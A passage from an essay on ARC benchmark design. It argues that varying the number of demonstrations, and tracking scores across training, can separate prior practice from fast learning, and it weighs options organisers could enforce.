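The solvers in the following table are invented and work like those in the earlier calculation. The practised solver starts with 16 possible rules and gets 2 bits of information from each demonstration. The fast and slow learners both start with 4,096 possible rules, but the fast learner gets 6 bits from each demonstration and the slow learner gets 2. Each solver has two attempts, and the rules that remain after the demonstrations all give different answers.

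| Demonstrations | Practised solver | Fast learner | Slow learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 3% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 12.5% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A benchmark that always gave two demonstrations would score the practised solver and the fast learner equally, and one that always gave eight would score all three solvers equally. Only the test with one demonstration separates practice from fast learning. The practised solver already scores high on that test and has less to gain from more demonstrations, while the fast learner improves from almost nothing to a perfect score.

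Real tasks would give smoother curves, but when one demonstration fits many rules, a solver should still do well only if it has a good idea of which rules the designers prefer. People have such ideas too, so organisers should test them on the same reduced puzzles. If a model far outperforms people when both see one demonstration, but not when both see four, it has probably learned what ARC puzzles tend to be like.

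A solver that starts low may still have practised heavily. The transformers in the regression experiments had done so, yet they needed several demonstrations per task because they had learned a method rather than a short list of likely answers. Varying the demonstrations can therefore reveal narrow practice better than it reveals broad practice in working out rules.

Researchers can also plot scores against the amount of training instead of the number of demonstrations, which shows how much training each gain required, information that a final score alone leaves out. BabyLM requires entrants to submit saved versions of their model from throughout training, starting at one million words, so that the organisers can compare how quickly the models learn. *arc tiny transformer models*, a published collection of small networks, reports ARC-AGI-1 scores for a 50-million-parameter model at several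 points in training. The model scored 0.75% after 100 million tokens, 5.1% after 1.1 billion and 9% after 3 billion.

An experiment by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues provides a similar check on models whose earlier training is unknown. Some older models rose more than ten points from chance level when given the practice questions, while newer ones gained comparatively little. A small gain suggests that a model has already had such practice, but it could also mean that the model can't learn much from the questions.

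Testing with several numbers of demonstrations creates practical problems. ARC tasks usually have only three demonstrations, so designers would have to write more for each hidden rule and check that people can still solve the versions with fewer. The order of demonstrations also matters, because one may reveal more than another. Testing with four different numbers costs roughly four times as much as testing with one, unless the organiser uses fewer tasks, which makes the curves less reliable. Continual-ARC avoids some of these problems by letting solvers ask for demonstrations and penalising each request.

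### What organisers could enforce

| Method | What it controls or reveals | Main cost | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed training data | Limits practice, but not knowledge built into the program | Excludes the leading models | Feasible for small systems that organisers can retrain |
| Equal practice | Reduces differences in practice between models | A training run for every model | Feasible with open weights, otherwise needs the company's help |
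| Disclosure | Reveals practice but does not limit it | A second training run to measure the effect | Needs open data or an auditor |
| Varied demonstrations | Shows how much a solver seems to know at the start | More demonstrations and several tests | Feasible through an ordinary API |

Varying the number of demonstrations is the only one of these measures that an organiser could introduce alone for closed models. ARC Prize could start by hiding some of the demonstrations in the public tasks and using Hodel's generators to add more where needed. The public scores would partly reflect memorisation, but the trial would show whether the curves differ enough between models to justify writing extra demonstrations for the hidden sets.

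Fixed training data would suit a separate competition for small systems. A full training run of Vakde's entry costs 67 cents, so organisers could repeat an entry like it many times with different random starting weights to see how much of its score was luck.
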